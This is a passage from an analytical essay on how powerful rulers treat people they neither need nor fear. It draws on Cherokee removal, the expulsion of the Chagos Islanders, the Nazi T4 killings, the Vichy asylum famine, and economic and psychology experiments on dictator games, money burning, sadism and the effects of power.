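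The Cherokee, who lived mainly in Georgia and neighbouring states, show that people could lose their land even when they posed little threat. Cherokee soldiers had fought for Andrew Jackson against a faction of the Creek nation in 1814. By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, and many farmed much as their white neighbours did. But planters wanted their land for cotton, and prospectors found gold on it. In 1830 Jackson, by then president, signed the Indian Removal Act. The Cherokee resisted mainly in court, and in 1832 they won a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. A small faction signed a removal treaty in 1835 without the authority of the Cherokee government, and in 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the people who remained. About 16,000 Cherokee went west. A common estimate is that 4,000 died, mostly of disease, hunger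 and exposure in the camps and on the road.

Fear mattered more in 1807, when Thomas Jefferson expected tribes near Detroit to join Britain in a war against the United States. He warned that if Americans were forced to fight a tribe, they would not stop until it was "exterminated, or driven beyond the Mississippi". Esteban and colleagues begin their working paper with this warning. The threat was conditional on an attack, so it was partly deterrence. But Jefferson treated expulsion as an acceptable alternative to extermination, and expulsion would also have freed the land.

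Frontier settlers had reason to be afraid, since Native American fighters killed many of them. But much of that danger came from the settlers' own advance. Harmless neighbours can become dangerous when they have to fight for their land, and their resistance then becomes a reason to treat them as enemies. Fear may still explain why some campaigns ended in massacre rather than expulsion.

In California, settlers wanted Native people's labour as well as their land. A law of 1850 allowed settlers to force Native people to work for them, and ranchers used Native labour while miners nearby paid militias to kill Native people. The historian Benjamin Madley counts at least 9,492 killings of Native Californians by settlers, militiamen and soldiers between 1846 and 1873, and possibly more than 16,000. Other labourers kept arriving, so even useful workers were easy to replace.

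A society can also leave people alone when it doesn't much want their land. In 1858, after decades of war and deportation, the army gave up trying to remove the few hundred Seminoles who remained in the swamps of southern Florida. It had already spent tens of millions of dollars fighting them, and hardly any settlers wanted to live there.

Disease caused most of the collapse in the Native American population, and it often spread ahead of the settlers, so the total loss doesn't measure how many people settlers were willing to kill for land. But war and displacement made the epidemics deadlier.

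### The Chagos Islanders

The Chagos Islanders had no army and no history of revolt, so their removal comes closer to a case in which the ruler did not fear the people it expelled. The Chagos are a group of atolls in the middle of the Indian Ocean. Most of the islanders descended from enslaved Africans and later labourers whom plantation owners had brought in to produce coconuts. In November 1965 Britain separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius, which became independent in 1968, and turned them into the British Indian Ocean Territory. The United States wanted a military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia, with no civilians living there. In return, it secretly gave Britain a $14 million discount on Polaris missiles.

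By 1973 British officials had emptied the whole Chagos archipelago. They bought the plantations and closed them, and told islanders who had gone to Mauritius for a visit or medical treatment that they couldn't return. They shipped the others to Mauritius and the Seychelles, where many lived in poverty. Centrum.cz's *Británie vytvořila nové ostrovní území*, which draws on British parliamentary papers, puts the number displaced at 1,400 to 1,700, depending on the definition. Badshah's *Four Chagossians Return to Islands in Attempt to Stop British Transfer* (2026) puts it at up to 2,000.

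Officials cleared the outer islands to avoid having a permanent population anywhere in the territory, not to make room for the base. Peros Banhos, one of the atolls they emptied, is about 217 kilometres from Diego Garcia. A permanent population could have claimed self-government, with support at the United Nations, and might eventually have asked the base to leave. British officials therefore preferred to describe the islanders as temporary plantation workers, although many families had lived there for generations. They were afraid of what other governments might do with the islanders' legal rights, but hardly at all of the islanders themselves.

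The islanders could also have been useful to the base, which needs cooks, cleaners and builders and has long brought them in from abroad, many from the Philippines. Those workers leave when their contracts end and acquire no right to the island. The British and American governments seem to have accepted civilians there but objected to residents with a claim to the place.

The islanders are still trying to return. The Independent's *Where are the Chagos Islands and why are they so important?* puts the number of exiles and their descendants at about 10,000. The islanders won their case in the English High Court in 2000, but a British order of 2004 again denied anyone the right to live in the territory, and the House of Lords upheld the order by three votes to two in 2008. The International Court of Justice advised in 2019 that Britain had unlawfully separated the islands from Mauritius.

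In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty over the archipelago. According to E-International Relations' *Chagos Deal Is Done* (2025), Britain would keep the use of Diego Garcia for 99 years, for about £101 million a year, and Mauritius could resettle people on the other islands. Britain would also put £40 million into a trust fund for the islanders, which is less than five months' rent and about £4,000 for each of the 10,000 people. A UN committee on racial discrimination urged both governments not to ratify the treaty, because it might perpetuate the original violation of the islanders' rights.

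The treaty has not entered into force. According to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026), the two prime ministers agreed on 4 November 2026 only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, and Mauritius has warned that it may go to court.

On 16 February 2026, four Chagos islanders tried to return, landing without a permit on Île du Coin, in Peros Banhos, and pitching tents. One was Michel Mandarin, aged 74, whom the British had removed from the island when he was 14. Officials issued removal notices two days later. According to The Rio Times' *Chagos Court Ruling Due on Islanders' Rights* (2026), the territory's Supreme Court cancelled the notices on 31 March and declared the ban on residence unlawful, but did not give the men a right to set up a permanent camp.

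The territory's Court of Appeal reversed that judgment on 12 November. allAfrica's *Revers cinglant pour Mandarin et ses compagnons, les avis d'expulsion rétablis* (2026) reports that the court reinstated the notices and ruled that only courts in Britain could decide whether the ban itself was lawful. The islanders disagree about tactics. Olivier Bancoult, who leads the Chagos Refugees Group, had opposed the landing as illegal. His group is registering people for a visit in 2027.

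### Whether abundance would remove the motive

A ruler's great wealth is much safer for people who claim a fixed amount than for people who claim a share of it. Suppose the 4 million imaginary Lowlanders need $1,000 each a year to live on, or $4 billion in all. That is 40 per cent of an oil income of $10 billion, but only 0.4 per cent of an income of $1,000 billion. At the higher income, a ruler with even a slight preference for keeping them alive would pay it. If they are instead entitled to 20 per cent of the oil money, their claim rises from $2 billion to $200 billion as he gets richer. Esteban and colleagues assume a claim of this second kind, which is why more resource income makes killing more likely in their model.

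But a ruler who doesn't care about the Lowlanders at all has no reason to spend even $4 billion on them. He would compare that sum with the cost of expelling or killing them, which his wealth might also make easier to afford.

Land is harder to make abundant than money, because people want particular places. Americans in 1830 had enormous areas of thinly settled land, but Georgia's planters wanted the part where the Cherokee lived. Diego Garcia was worth little except for its coconuts until the American navy began looking for remote bases. The United States was then the richest country in the world, and its wealth had helped create the demand for the island.

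In the 1870s the Osage, a Native American nation from the central United States, bought a rocky reservation in what is now Oklahoma, partly because they thought white farmers wouldn't want it. It turned out to contain one of the country's largest oilfields. The Osage had kept the mineral rights, and each person on the tribal roll received an equal share of the income. By the early 1920s this had made them extremely rich, and white neighbours, some of whom had married into Osage families, murdered at least two dozen of them, in many cases to inherit their shares. The killers were private individuals, not a government, but they had the motive in Esteban and colleagues' model, because they didn't need the Osage alive and could gain the oil money by killing them.

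Abundance could also make it cheap to remove people decently, by paying them enough to move willingly or building them somewhere better to live. Britain could easily have done this for fewer than 2,000 islanders. It gave Mauritius £650,000 for their resettlement, but the money reached them only several years later. In 1982 it gave another £4 million, about £3,000 each, and officials asked the islanders to sign away their right to go home in return.

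## Unneeded people in the state's care: psychiatric patients in wartime Germany and France

Patients in a state asylum have no land for a government to take, but they fill beds and eat food at its expense. Germany and France both held large numbers of these patients during the Second World War. Most did little work, hardly any could have harmed the government, and all relied on it for food and heating. German officials organised the killing of their patients. About 45,000 French patients died of hunger or illnesses it caused, although French officials did not organise killings.

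The patients were not completely useless. Many worked in asylum kitchens, workshops and farms, and in both countries this improved their chances of surviving.

### How the T4 programme chose its victims

Adolf Hitler authorised the killing of adult patients in a note that he signed in October 1939 and backdated to 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland. It empowered Philipp Bouhler, who ran Hitler's private chancellery, and Karl Brandt, one of his doctors, to let physicians grant a "mercy death" to incurable patients. The note served mainly to reassure doctors and nurses that nobody would prosecute them for murder, though it was not a law. Historians call the programme T4, after its office at Tiergartenstraße 4 in Berlin.

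Asylum directors filled in a questionnaire about each patient and sent it to Berlin. Three psychiatrists each marked a copy with a plus for death or a minus for life, usually without having seen the patient, and a senior colleague made the final decision. The reviewers included university professors and hospital directors, as *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* notes. One of them reviewed more than 2,000 forms in under three weeks. Staff then took the chosen patients to one of six killing centres, gassed them with carbon monoxide and burned the bodies. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, relatives often received a false cause of death, such as appendicitis or pneumonia.

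The questionnaire included a question about the patient's work. T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults*, from the website of the programme's memorial, calls performance at work a decisive criterion. Patients who worked productively and without supervision had the best chance of survival, while those who could only pluck horsehair, weave mats or glue bags were in great danger. The reviewers also tended to condemn patients who were bedridden or restless and so cost more to look after. Most of the victims were women, mainly because the asylums rated their capacity for work lower than men's. Some directors thought the government was looking for workers to conscript, so they understated what their best patients could do to avoid losing them. This made the reviewers more likely to choose those patients to die.

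Whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference to the decision to kill a patient. Although the regime was preoccupied with heredity, it already had a law for sterilising people with hereditary illnesses, and patients locked in an asylum were unlikely to have children anyway. Race did matter, because from 1940 the programme killed Jewish patients regardless of how well they could work.

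### What the killing saved

T4's statisticians calculated how much money the programme had saved. American military police found their 39-page document in 1945 at Hartheim castle, a killing centre near Linz in Austria. *Eutanasia selvaggia e Aktion 14 F 13*, an exhibition panel from the Comune di Modena in Italy, reports that the document listed 70,273 "disinfections", meaning gassings, and savings of more than 885 million Reichsmarks. The document also expressed the savings as quantities of food, including 4.8 million kilograms of bread and nearly 20 million kilograms of potatoes.

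The 885 million marks that the panel describes as an annual saving covers ten years. The statisticians assumed that each victim would have cost 3.50 marks a day and lived for another ten years. For 70,273 people, at 360 days a year, that comes to 885.4 million marks, or about 89 million a year.

That was a trivial sum for wartime Germany. *Mission sur le drame que les personnes handicapées mentales ou malades psychiques* (Azéma, 2015), a report to the French government, puts the payments Germany extracted from occupied France at 400 million francs a day in 1940 and 300 million in 1941. At the official rate of 20 francs to the mark, a year's savings from T4 equalled four to six days of these payments.

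Officials had complained about the cost of patients well before the war. In about 1938, the Nazi Party told readers of a poster that one man with a hereditary illness would cost the community 60,000 marks over his lifetime, and that this was their money too. According to Consider the Source New York, an educational site, cuts to asylum food and nursing deepened from 1933 and fell hardest on patients whom officials considered incurable or unfit to work. Nazis called such people "useless eaters". The government could pay for rearmament, so it could also have paid for these patients' food, but it thought they didn't deserve it.

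Esteban and colleagues' model of mass killing doesn't predict T4, because the patients had no means of enforcing a claim on the German state. The state had already cut their food and could have cut it further, but it killed them anyway. The organisers expected the killings to free hospital space, which cutting food would not have done, and in that respect T4 was removal. But a government short of beds can also crowd its wards or send patients home. The T4 organisers preferred killing because they believed the patients' lives had no value, seeing them either as a burden or as a defect in the nation.

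Viktor Brack, who helped run the programme, later said that it was based on sympathy for the patients, in a statement reprinted by JewishGen, a Jewish genealogy organisation. The way patients were selected doesn't support this. Sympathy would have led reviewers to ask how much a patient suffered, but the programme's reviewers mainly asked how much he could do. They don't seem to have wanted the patients to suffer, though, whereas some ideologies make suffering a goal.

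### The halt of 1941 and the killing that followed

The organisers failed to keep T4 secret. Families received implausible death notices, and people living near the killing centres saw buses arrive full and leave empty. On 3 August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon. He asked what would happen to crippled soldiers and old people if the state could kill anyone unproductive. Hitler suspended the gassing of patients later that month.

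The patients could not put pressure on Hitler themselves, but they had parents, siblings and fellow Catholics whom he needed to work and fight. People a ruler neither needs nor fears may therefore get some protection from those he does need or fear. How much the protests achieved is uncertain. The programme had by then killed about as many people as its planners had intended in 1939, which may have made it easier to stop. Its staff were also about to become useful elsewhere, and many went on to run the death camps of Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where the Germans murdered Jews.

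After the halt, doctors and nurses killed patients inside ordinary asylums with drug overdoses and starvation, which were easier to pass off as natural deaths. Comune di Modena reports that 470 patients died in 1941, 737 in 1942 and 753 in 1943 at Eichberg, an asylum in western Germany with about 1,500 patients. The annual death rate rose from 31 to 50 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent in German asylums before the war.

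Patients' capacity for work still affected how they were treated. On 30 November 1942 Bavaria's interior ministry told asylums to give better food to patients who did useful work, at the expense of those who didn't. Some asylums then fed the others little except boiled vegetables without fat, a diet that usually killed them within a few months.

Staff at the killing centres also murdered people whose labour had protected them only while they could work. According to the Documentation Centre of Austrian Resistance (DÖW), staff at Hartheim killed between 8,000 and 10,000 concentration camp prisoners in 1941–42 and 1944, along with several hundred forced labourers from eastern Europe who could no longer work.

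Azéma estimates that the Nazis killed at least 200,000, and more probably 250,000, disabled people and psychiatric patients within the enlarged Reich. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide* cites about 275,000, from the Nuremberg trials. More than half of the victims died after the official end of the programme.

### Hunger in French asylums

After France's defeat in June 1940, Marshal Philippe Pétain led an authoritarian government from the town of Vichy and collaborated with the German occupiers. Germany took a growing share of French food, including nearly a quarter of the country's meat and 17 per cent of its bread grain in 1942–43.

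From September 1940 the Vichy government rationed food, using a different card for each category of person. When someone entered hospital, officials suspended their card and gave the hospital vouchers based on its number of patients. Psychiatric patients fell into category A, for adults who did no heavy labour. Caire (2006), in *À propos de l'hécatombe par carence dans les hôpitaux psychiatriques français*, puts the category A ration at about 1,200 calories a day, roughly two thirds of what a person needs to survive.

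Psychiatric patients were entitled to the same ration as other adults in their category, and at first general hospitals received no more either. But people outside could barter, queue, visit a cousin with a farm or buy on the black market, while locked-in patients had only the official ration, and sometimes less because some staff stole food. Patients could therefore die because of the rationing rules without any official having singled them out. The share of patients who died each year rose from 6.5 per cent in 1939 to around 18 per cent in 1942.

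Caire, a psychiatrist, gives good evidence that hunger was the main cause of the deaths. Patients who received visits and parcels, or who worked in the kitchens, survived, while the others died in great numbers. Asylums with better supplies had fewer deaths. At Rodez, in the rural south, the chief doctor Gaston Ferdière bought food on the black market and put his patients to work on the asylum's land. The writer Antonin Artaud arrived there in February 1943, starving and filthy, and soon gained 13 kilograms. Friends in Paris had arranged his transfer. The painter Séraphine Louis had nobody to do the same for her, and died in the asylum at Clermont-de-l'Oise in August 1942.

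Hospital registers rarely list hunger as the cause of death, so historians have estimated the number of victims by comparing wartime deaths with the number expected at pre-war death rates. Azéma reports that 78,287 people died in French psychiatric hospitals between 1940 and 1945, at least 43,000 more than would have died at pre-war rates. Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen, who wrote the standard book on the famine, *L'hécatombe des fous*, puts the excess at between 44,162 and 45,161, according to Lhuissier's review of the book.

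### A refusal in March and a supplement in December

The French government knew about the deaths early on. In December 1940 a magistrate in Toulouse opened an inquiry into 15 suspicious deaths at the city's psychiatric hospital. The experts he appointed blamed the cold, cuts in the hospital's food and caseloads of more than 800 patients per doctor. He dropped the case, although handwritten notes on the file suggest that the justice minister's office was not convinced. In October 1941 the Société médico-psychologique, to which nearly all the hospital psychiatrists belonged, appealed to the government for help.

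In its reply, a circular of 3 March 1942, the health ministry acknowledged that deaths had risen abnormally and that the patients' rations were too small. But it refused to increase them, because the food would have to come from "the active elements of the population", especially children and workers. It advised hospitals to inspect meals, cultivate more land and get workers' ration cards for patients who had jobs.

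Like the reasoning in Berlin, this was a judgement about usefulness. The state neglected the patients with full knowledge of the consequences, and because it kept them locked up and controlled their food, this was abandonment. Vichy was also delivering food to Germany at the time, so its conduct in those months probably falls somewhere between recklessness and indifference in Marcus's scheme of famine crimes.

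The ministry reversed its decision on 4 December 1942. In a new circular, it granted every psychiatric patient extra rations, including a kilogram of potatoes and 250 grams of pasta a week, and allowed a quarter of the patients a richer diet that had mostly gone to people with tuberculosis. Von Bueltzingsloewen calculated that the extra rations for every patient came to about 220 calories a day, which would have raised a 1,200-calorie ration by nearly a fifth. At the Maison-Blanche hospital near Paris, the death rate fell from 29.4 per cent in 1942 to 18 per cent in 1943.

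The extra food was only one reason for the improvement. Lhuissier mentions that asylums had fewer patients by then and that their farms were producing more, and the frailest patients had presumably already died. Some departments failed to deliver what the circular promised. But even Lucien Bonnafé, a psychiatrist and a severe critic of Vichy, accepted that the circular eased the famine.

Nobody has found a document explaining why the government changed its mind. The psychiatrists had kept up their pressure, most publicly at a congress in Montpellier in October 1942. The new minister responsible for food supplies, Max Bonnafous, was married to Hélène Sérieux, a psychiatrist and the daughter of a psychiatrist. Historians think she probably influenced him, and her influence may have saved thousands of lives.

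### Whether Vichy meant the patients to die

In 1987 the psychiatrist Max Lafont published a book about the famine called *L'Extermination douce* ("the gentle extermination"). Others went further and suggested that Vichy had been following the German example. Armand Ajzenberg's *Abandon à la mort* (2012) counts 76,000 deaths, including patients who would have died in peacetime too. It argues that Vichy's leaders knew of the danger by the spring of 1941 and could have helped the patients by taking a crumb or two of bread a day from each French person.

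Ajzenberg is right about how little food everyone else would have had to give up. If there were about 100,000 patients, giving each an extra 220 calories a day would have taken about half a calorie a day from each of France's 40 million people, or about a fifth of a gram of bread. Even an extra 1,000 calories per patient would have taken only about a gram of bread a day from each person.

In her chapter of Bailer and Wetzel's *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (2019), Von Bueltzingsloewen rejects the charge that Vichy exterminated psychiatric patients. She argues that Vichy shared responsibility for the famine, because it chose to collaborate and gave in to German demands for food, but that it did not organise the deaths. Azéma, who reviewed the dispute for the French government in 2015, agreed with her. He and Caire point out that asylum patients with tuberculosis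 received the same extra food as other tuberculosis patients, that the authorities severely punished staff who stole from patients, and that doctors kept trying new treatments. About 50,000 residents of hospices for the old and disabled also starved, after receiving smaller food supplements than the psychiatric patients did. A government trying to eliminate the mentally ill would be unlikely to feed them better than other dependants.

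Neither Lafont nor Ajzenberg found an order to let the patients die. Ajzenberg replies that it hardly matters whether anyone wrote the policy down. Azéma thinks no historian can accept this, but Ajzenberg has a point. Letting people starve requires no organisation, unlike gassing 70,000 people, which required offices, buses and technicians and left records even though the organisers tried to hide it. The lack of an order is therefore weak evidence that ministers wanted the patients to live.

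The December circular is much better evidence of the government's intentions. If the government had wanted the patients dead, it only had to leave the rations as they were. It had no obvious reason to fear the consequences, since the patients were isolated and few people outside the hospitals were protesting. The circular doesn't excuse the earlier refusal, when the government knew that patients were dying and gave priority to people it thought more useful. But the government was indifferent to the patients rather than intent on killing them, and it relented once a few people with access to ministers pressed the patients' case.

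Indifference to the patients was widespread. Many families did not respond when doctors wrote that a relative was dying. The Secours National, France's main relief organisation, did not help in psychiatric hospitals, and von Bueltzingsloewen thinks so many patients died largely because they were isolated. Some French doctors also thought feeding the patients was a poor use of food. In February 1943 a member of the Academy of Medicine's rationing commission objected to the patients' new ration supplement. But von Bueltzingsloewen found no French psychiatrist who used the occupation to call for killing incurable patients, whereas most German hospital psychiatrists took part in T4 or at least consented to it.

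### Whether scarcity explains both

Food, fuel and nurses were short in both countries during the war, and the weakest people usually suffer first in a shortage. This largely explains the deaths in France, though not those in Germany. French deaths followed the food supply, and without the German requisitions most of the victims would probably have lived. But scarcity doesn't explain why psychiatric patients fared so much worse than most other people, or why the government helped them in December after refusing in March. Food was even scarcer by December, because the Allied landings in North Africa had cut France off from its colonies there.

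Patients can also die of neglect in a country with a much milder shortage. *Shackles and Chains*, a study of English asylums in the First World War, reports that patients' annual death rate rose from around 10 per cent to 20 per cent. The influenza pandemic caused little of the increase, and infectious disease was far less common in the general population. The study attributes the increase partly to neglect and penny-pinching by the people in charge.

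The explanation works badly for Germany. Bouhler and Brandt were recruiting doctors in the summer of 1939, before the war began. Germans ate better than the French for most of the war, partly because they were eating French food, and German officials deliberately kept French rations below German ones. Germany was much hungrier in the First World War, when about 70,000 more asylum patients died than in normal times, but the government at the time had no programme to kill them.

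In 1942, Bavaria issued an order to take food from psychiatric patients who couldn't work. Four days later, Vichy ordered extra food for all psychiatric patients, including those who did no work, even though it had less food to distribute.

Alsace, a French region that Germany annexed in 1940, allows a small but more direct comparison. German officials sent 49 patients from the asylum at Stephansfeld to Hadamar, one of the T4 centres, where staff killed them. Hitler considered Alsace German, so he applied German policy to its patients. He showed no interest in killing patients in the rest of France, whose people he did not think worth improving.

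The war did make T4 easier to carry out. Brandt testified after the war that Hitler told him in 1935 he would wait until wartime to have incurable patients killed, because he expected less resistance from the churches then. If Brandt was telling the truth, Hitler wanted to kill the patients four years before the war began, so wartime shortages were not his original reason.

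## How people treat those who can neither help nor harm them: experiments and motives

The officials in Berlin and Vichy who decided what happened to asylum patients had superiors to satisfy, a war to think about and, in Germany, an ideology to serve. An experimenter can remove most of these pressures by giving one person complete control over a stranger's money and recording what that person does with it. The sums are small and the control lasts about an hour, but experimenters can change one condition at a time, which is impossible with historical cases.

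### Dividing money with someone who can't refuse

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum such as $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything, so the proposer needs her consent and has reason to fear her anger. In the dictator game, the "dictator" divides the money and the other player gets whatever he leaves. They usually never meet or play again, so she can neither help nor harm him.

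In the dictator game, a player who responded only to need and fear would keep all the money. In *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011), the legal scholar Christoph Engel combined results from more than 600 versions of the game. Dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money on average. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything. In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse the offer, offers average about 40 per cent. The comparison is rough, because different people played the two games, but it suggests that most of what people offer a stranger doesn't depend on her power to refuse.

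Some of this generosity may come from how experimenters set up the game. If an experimenter hands someone $5 and asks how much he would like to share, giving nothing is the meanest thing he can do. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested this with students at the University of Maryland. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 that he could share. In some versions he could also take money from the other player.

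| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave anything | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In the third version, the median dictator took $4.50. In the fourth, both players had spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, and only 13 of the 47 dictators took anything. About two thirds neither gave nor took.

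Nicholas Bardsley had already run a similar experiment, in which dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. The option of taking also reduced generosity there, and he suspected that giving in dictator games was largely an artefact of the experiment. Engel pooled the studies and found no significant effect of such an option. However, *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, cites a re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014) that upheld most of Engel's results but found a significant effect of taking.

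Rulers can nearly always take, so List's third and fourth versions are probably a better guide to them than Engel's average. The better fit of the two depends on whether the ruler thinks his subjects earned what they have. He may respect a farmer's savings but feel as free to keep oil income, which he thinks nobody worked for, as List's students felt to keep money they hadn't earned.

### Destroying a stranger's money

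Taking someone's money can be greed. To look for a wish to harm, experimenters let people destroy money that they can't keep.

*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) describes an experiment in which 40 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, every student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. In the open version, partners could see exactly what the other had done, and students destroyed something in 8.5 per cent of decisions. In the hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so the victim usually couldn't tell whom to blame, and the rate was 39.4 per cent.

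Envy doesn't seem to explain this, because students who had earned little destroyed no more than the others. Nor did the amount they destroyed depend on how much they had just lost. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that people enjoy being nasty, but acknowledged that students may have expected their partners to be nasty and acted first. The difference between the two versions also suggests that fear of retaliation held many students back.

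The destruction in an earlier experiment had more to do with fairness. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. They won money by betting, and two of the four also received an unearned bonus that everyone knew about. Players could then pay between 2 and 25 pence for each pound of other people's winnings they wanted to destroy. A majority (62.5 per cent) did so, and the average player lost nearly half his earnings. The richest players lost most, and those without a bonus seemed to care whether the others deserved their money.

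Raising the price of burning did little to discourage it, perhaps because the feelings behind it were strong. But roughly 30 per cent of the burners ended up with negative balances, which the experimenters reset to zero, so anyone who expected to lose everything could burn for free. Zizzo and Oswald checked for this and found that bankrupt players had burned only slightly more than others.

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with about 24,000 participants. People destroyed others' money in about 30 per cent of cases, and destroyed about a fifth of what they could have. They did this less when others were watching or when they thought the procedure had been fair. The paper found no sign that journals favoured studies with high rates of destruction.

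### When the victim can't strike back

In most of these experiments the players could hurt each other, so the 30 per cent includes people who acted out of fear. A ruler who fears nobody is closer to a player in a one-sided game, where only one player can hurt the other.

Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review four such experiments. In one by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to respond. The destruction rate was 77.8 per cent when both players had this power and zero when only one did. Simunovic and colleagues found that about half of players struck first when both could strike, against 4 per cent when only one could. If players could defend themselves instead, most of those who had chosen to strike did so. The other two experiments found more gratuitous harm. Kessler and colleagues reported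 a rate of 15.5 per cent, and Chowdhury and colleagues about 11 per cent among Americans who played online and knew nothing about the other person.

A similar figure comes from a one-round game by Abbink and Herrmann in which each player could destroy the other's money. When the loss could be blamed on chance, 25.8 per cent of participants destroyed money, and 56.3 per cent of those who did expected the other player to do the same to them. About 11 per cent of all participants therefore destroyed money without expecting the other player to destroy theirs.

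Fear, then, causes most of the destruction in these games. Without it, between none and about a sixth of people still destroy a helpless stranger's money. Price may explain part of this range, since destruction was free in Chowdhury's experiment but not in Abbink and de Haan's. Some of those who destroyed for free may have been bored rather than malicious, since Müller and colleagues found that participants destroyed much less when they had something else to do.

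Unequal wealth gives people another reason to destroy what others have. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* reports a version of money burning in which a random draw picked one player after everyone had decided, and only that player's decisions took effect. A player whose burning took effect therefore couldn't lose money to anyone else's. Almost half the players still chose to burn. A ruler richer than all his subjects has little reason to envy them, but he might still resent people who he thinks have more than they deserve.

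The people around a decision-maker also affect what he does. Bauer and colleagues, in experiments with more than 10,000 people, found that destruction rose from roughly 4 to 13 per cent when people decided in groups, where they could share responsibility, and fell again when they had to justify their choice. In another experiment, adolescents in eastern Slovakia were more than twice as likely to copy a destructive peer if the victim was Roma than if he belonged to their own ethnic group. They hardly discriminated when their peers behaved peacefully. A ruler surrounded by people who hate a minority might therefore treat it much worse than he would on his own.

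Poverty also seems to make people more destructive. Prediger and colleagues compared two otherwise similar groups of herders in southern Namibia, one on poor pasture and one on better pasture. Even among herders who didn't expect their partner to destroy anything, 22 per cent of those on poor pasture destroyed money, compared with 7 per cent of those on better pasture. A very rich ruler might therefore be less spiteful, though decades of scarcity may affect people in ways that sudden wealth doesn't undo.

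### Killing insects and blasting strangers with noise

Losing a few cents hardly hurts anybody, so the money experiments are weak evidence of whether people want others to suffer. The psychologists Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus tried to test that more directly in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). By "everyday" sadism they meant enjoyment of cruelty among ordinary people rather than criminals or psychiatric patients.

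In one experiment, researchers offered 71 students a choice of four unpleasant tasks. Nineteen chose to kill bugs, 19 to help someone else kill them, 24 to clean dirty toilets and nine to endure the pain of ice water. Those who chose to kill were given a coffee grinder and three woodlice, each in a cup labelled with a name, such as Muffin. A hidden barrier kept the woodlice safe, but the students heard a crunching sound. Those who chose to kill had the highest average scores on a questionnaire about sadism. Among students with high scores, they also reported more pleasure than those who chose another task.

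People may also choose to kill woodlice simply because it is more pleasant than cleaning a toilet, and few people worry much about insects, so the second experiment was more informative. Students played a computer game against an opponent who never seriously retaliated and whom they could punish with blasts of noise. Students who scored high for sadism, psychopathy or narcissism, or low for empathy, chose louder blasts. The experimenters then made students do a tedious task before they could deliver a blast. Only the sadism score predicted who would do the task.

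That result distinguishes cruelty from callousness. A callous person may hurt strangers when it is easy, but he won't go to any trouble to hurt them, just as a neglectful ruler won't pay to make people suffer.

Later studies have mostly supported the link between questionnaire scores and behaviour, though often with different tasks. In eight studies with 2,255 participants, David Chester and colleagues (2019) found that people with higher sadism scores were more aggressive toward both innocent people and people who had provoked them. Their pleasure depended on believing that the victim had suffered, and they tended to feel worse afterwards. Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues (2021) used a coffee grinder again, this time with maggots. Of 67 people who had been bored with a long film of a waterfall, 12 put at least one maggot through the grinder, compared with one of 62 who had watched something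 more interesting.

People who would neglect a helpless stranger may still dislike hurting her. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) asked people to trade money against real electric shocks, some for themselves and some for an anonymous person in another room who couldn't reward or punish them. On average, they gave up about twice as much money to spare the stranger a shock as to spare themselves one. Many people who would quietly keep a stranger's $5 would thus pay to prevent her pain, which should make torment much rarer than neglect.

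### Whether power changes people

The people in these experiments had power over one stranger for a few minutes. Someone who has had power over many people for years may behave differently, either because he has changed or because he no longer bothers to hide what he was like.

In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. The experiment is weak evidence of how people treat those who can neither help nor harm them, because recordings later showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough. In many other experiments, researchers only asked participants to remember a time when they had power, or to sit in a commanding posture. Some of the best-known results from that research did not replicate in larger studies.

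Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) ran a better test by giving people control over real money. Each leader divided money between himself and his followers, and could choose options that paid him more but reduced the total for the group. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders chose these options more often when they had three followers than when they had one, and more often when they had wider discretion. In another experiment, with 240 people, the researchers followed leaders over time. Those who scored high for honesty behaved better at first, but it didn't protect them from the effect of power later.

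These leaders became greedier, but Nathanael Fast and colleagues (2012) found something closer to cruelty. They gave participants a role with high or low power, told them that others respected or looked down on it, and let them choose tasks for a partner. Participants with power but no respect picked the most demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog, while those with both did not. This was a single experiment with students, but the result would fit a ruler who controls everyone and suspects that they despise him.

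Seth Herd, who writes about AI, claims that secure power tends to improve people. These results don't test that claim, because no experimenter can make anyone feel permanently safe.

### Sadism and spite

Rulers could still have motives to harm people they neither need nor fear. The clearest is sadism. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2025) defines it as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some contexts. This means wanting suffering for its own sake, so the terror used to get rubber in Leopold's Congo doesn't count.

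Buhler's definition of sadism is broader than the usual one in two ways. It includes people who take no pleasure in suffering, such as a man who solemnly wants a murderer to suffer. It also includes people who want only some victims to suffer, because they think those victims deserve it. The definition covers everyone who would choose suffering even when it served no further purpose. That makes sadists of many people who support harsh punishment, which may seem to stretch the word too far, but the victims suffer whatever the motive.

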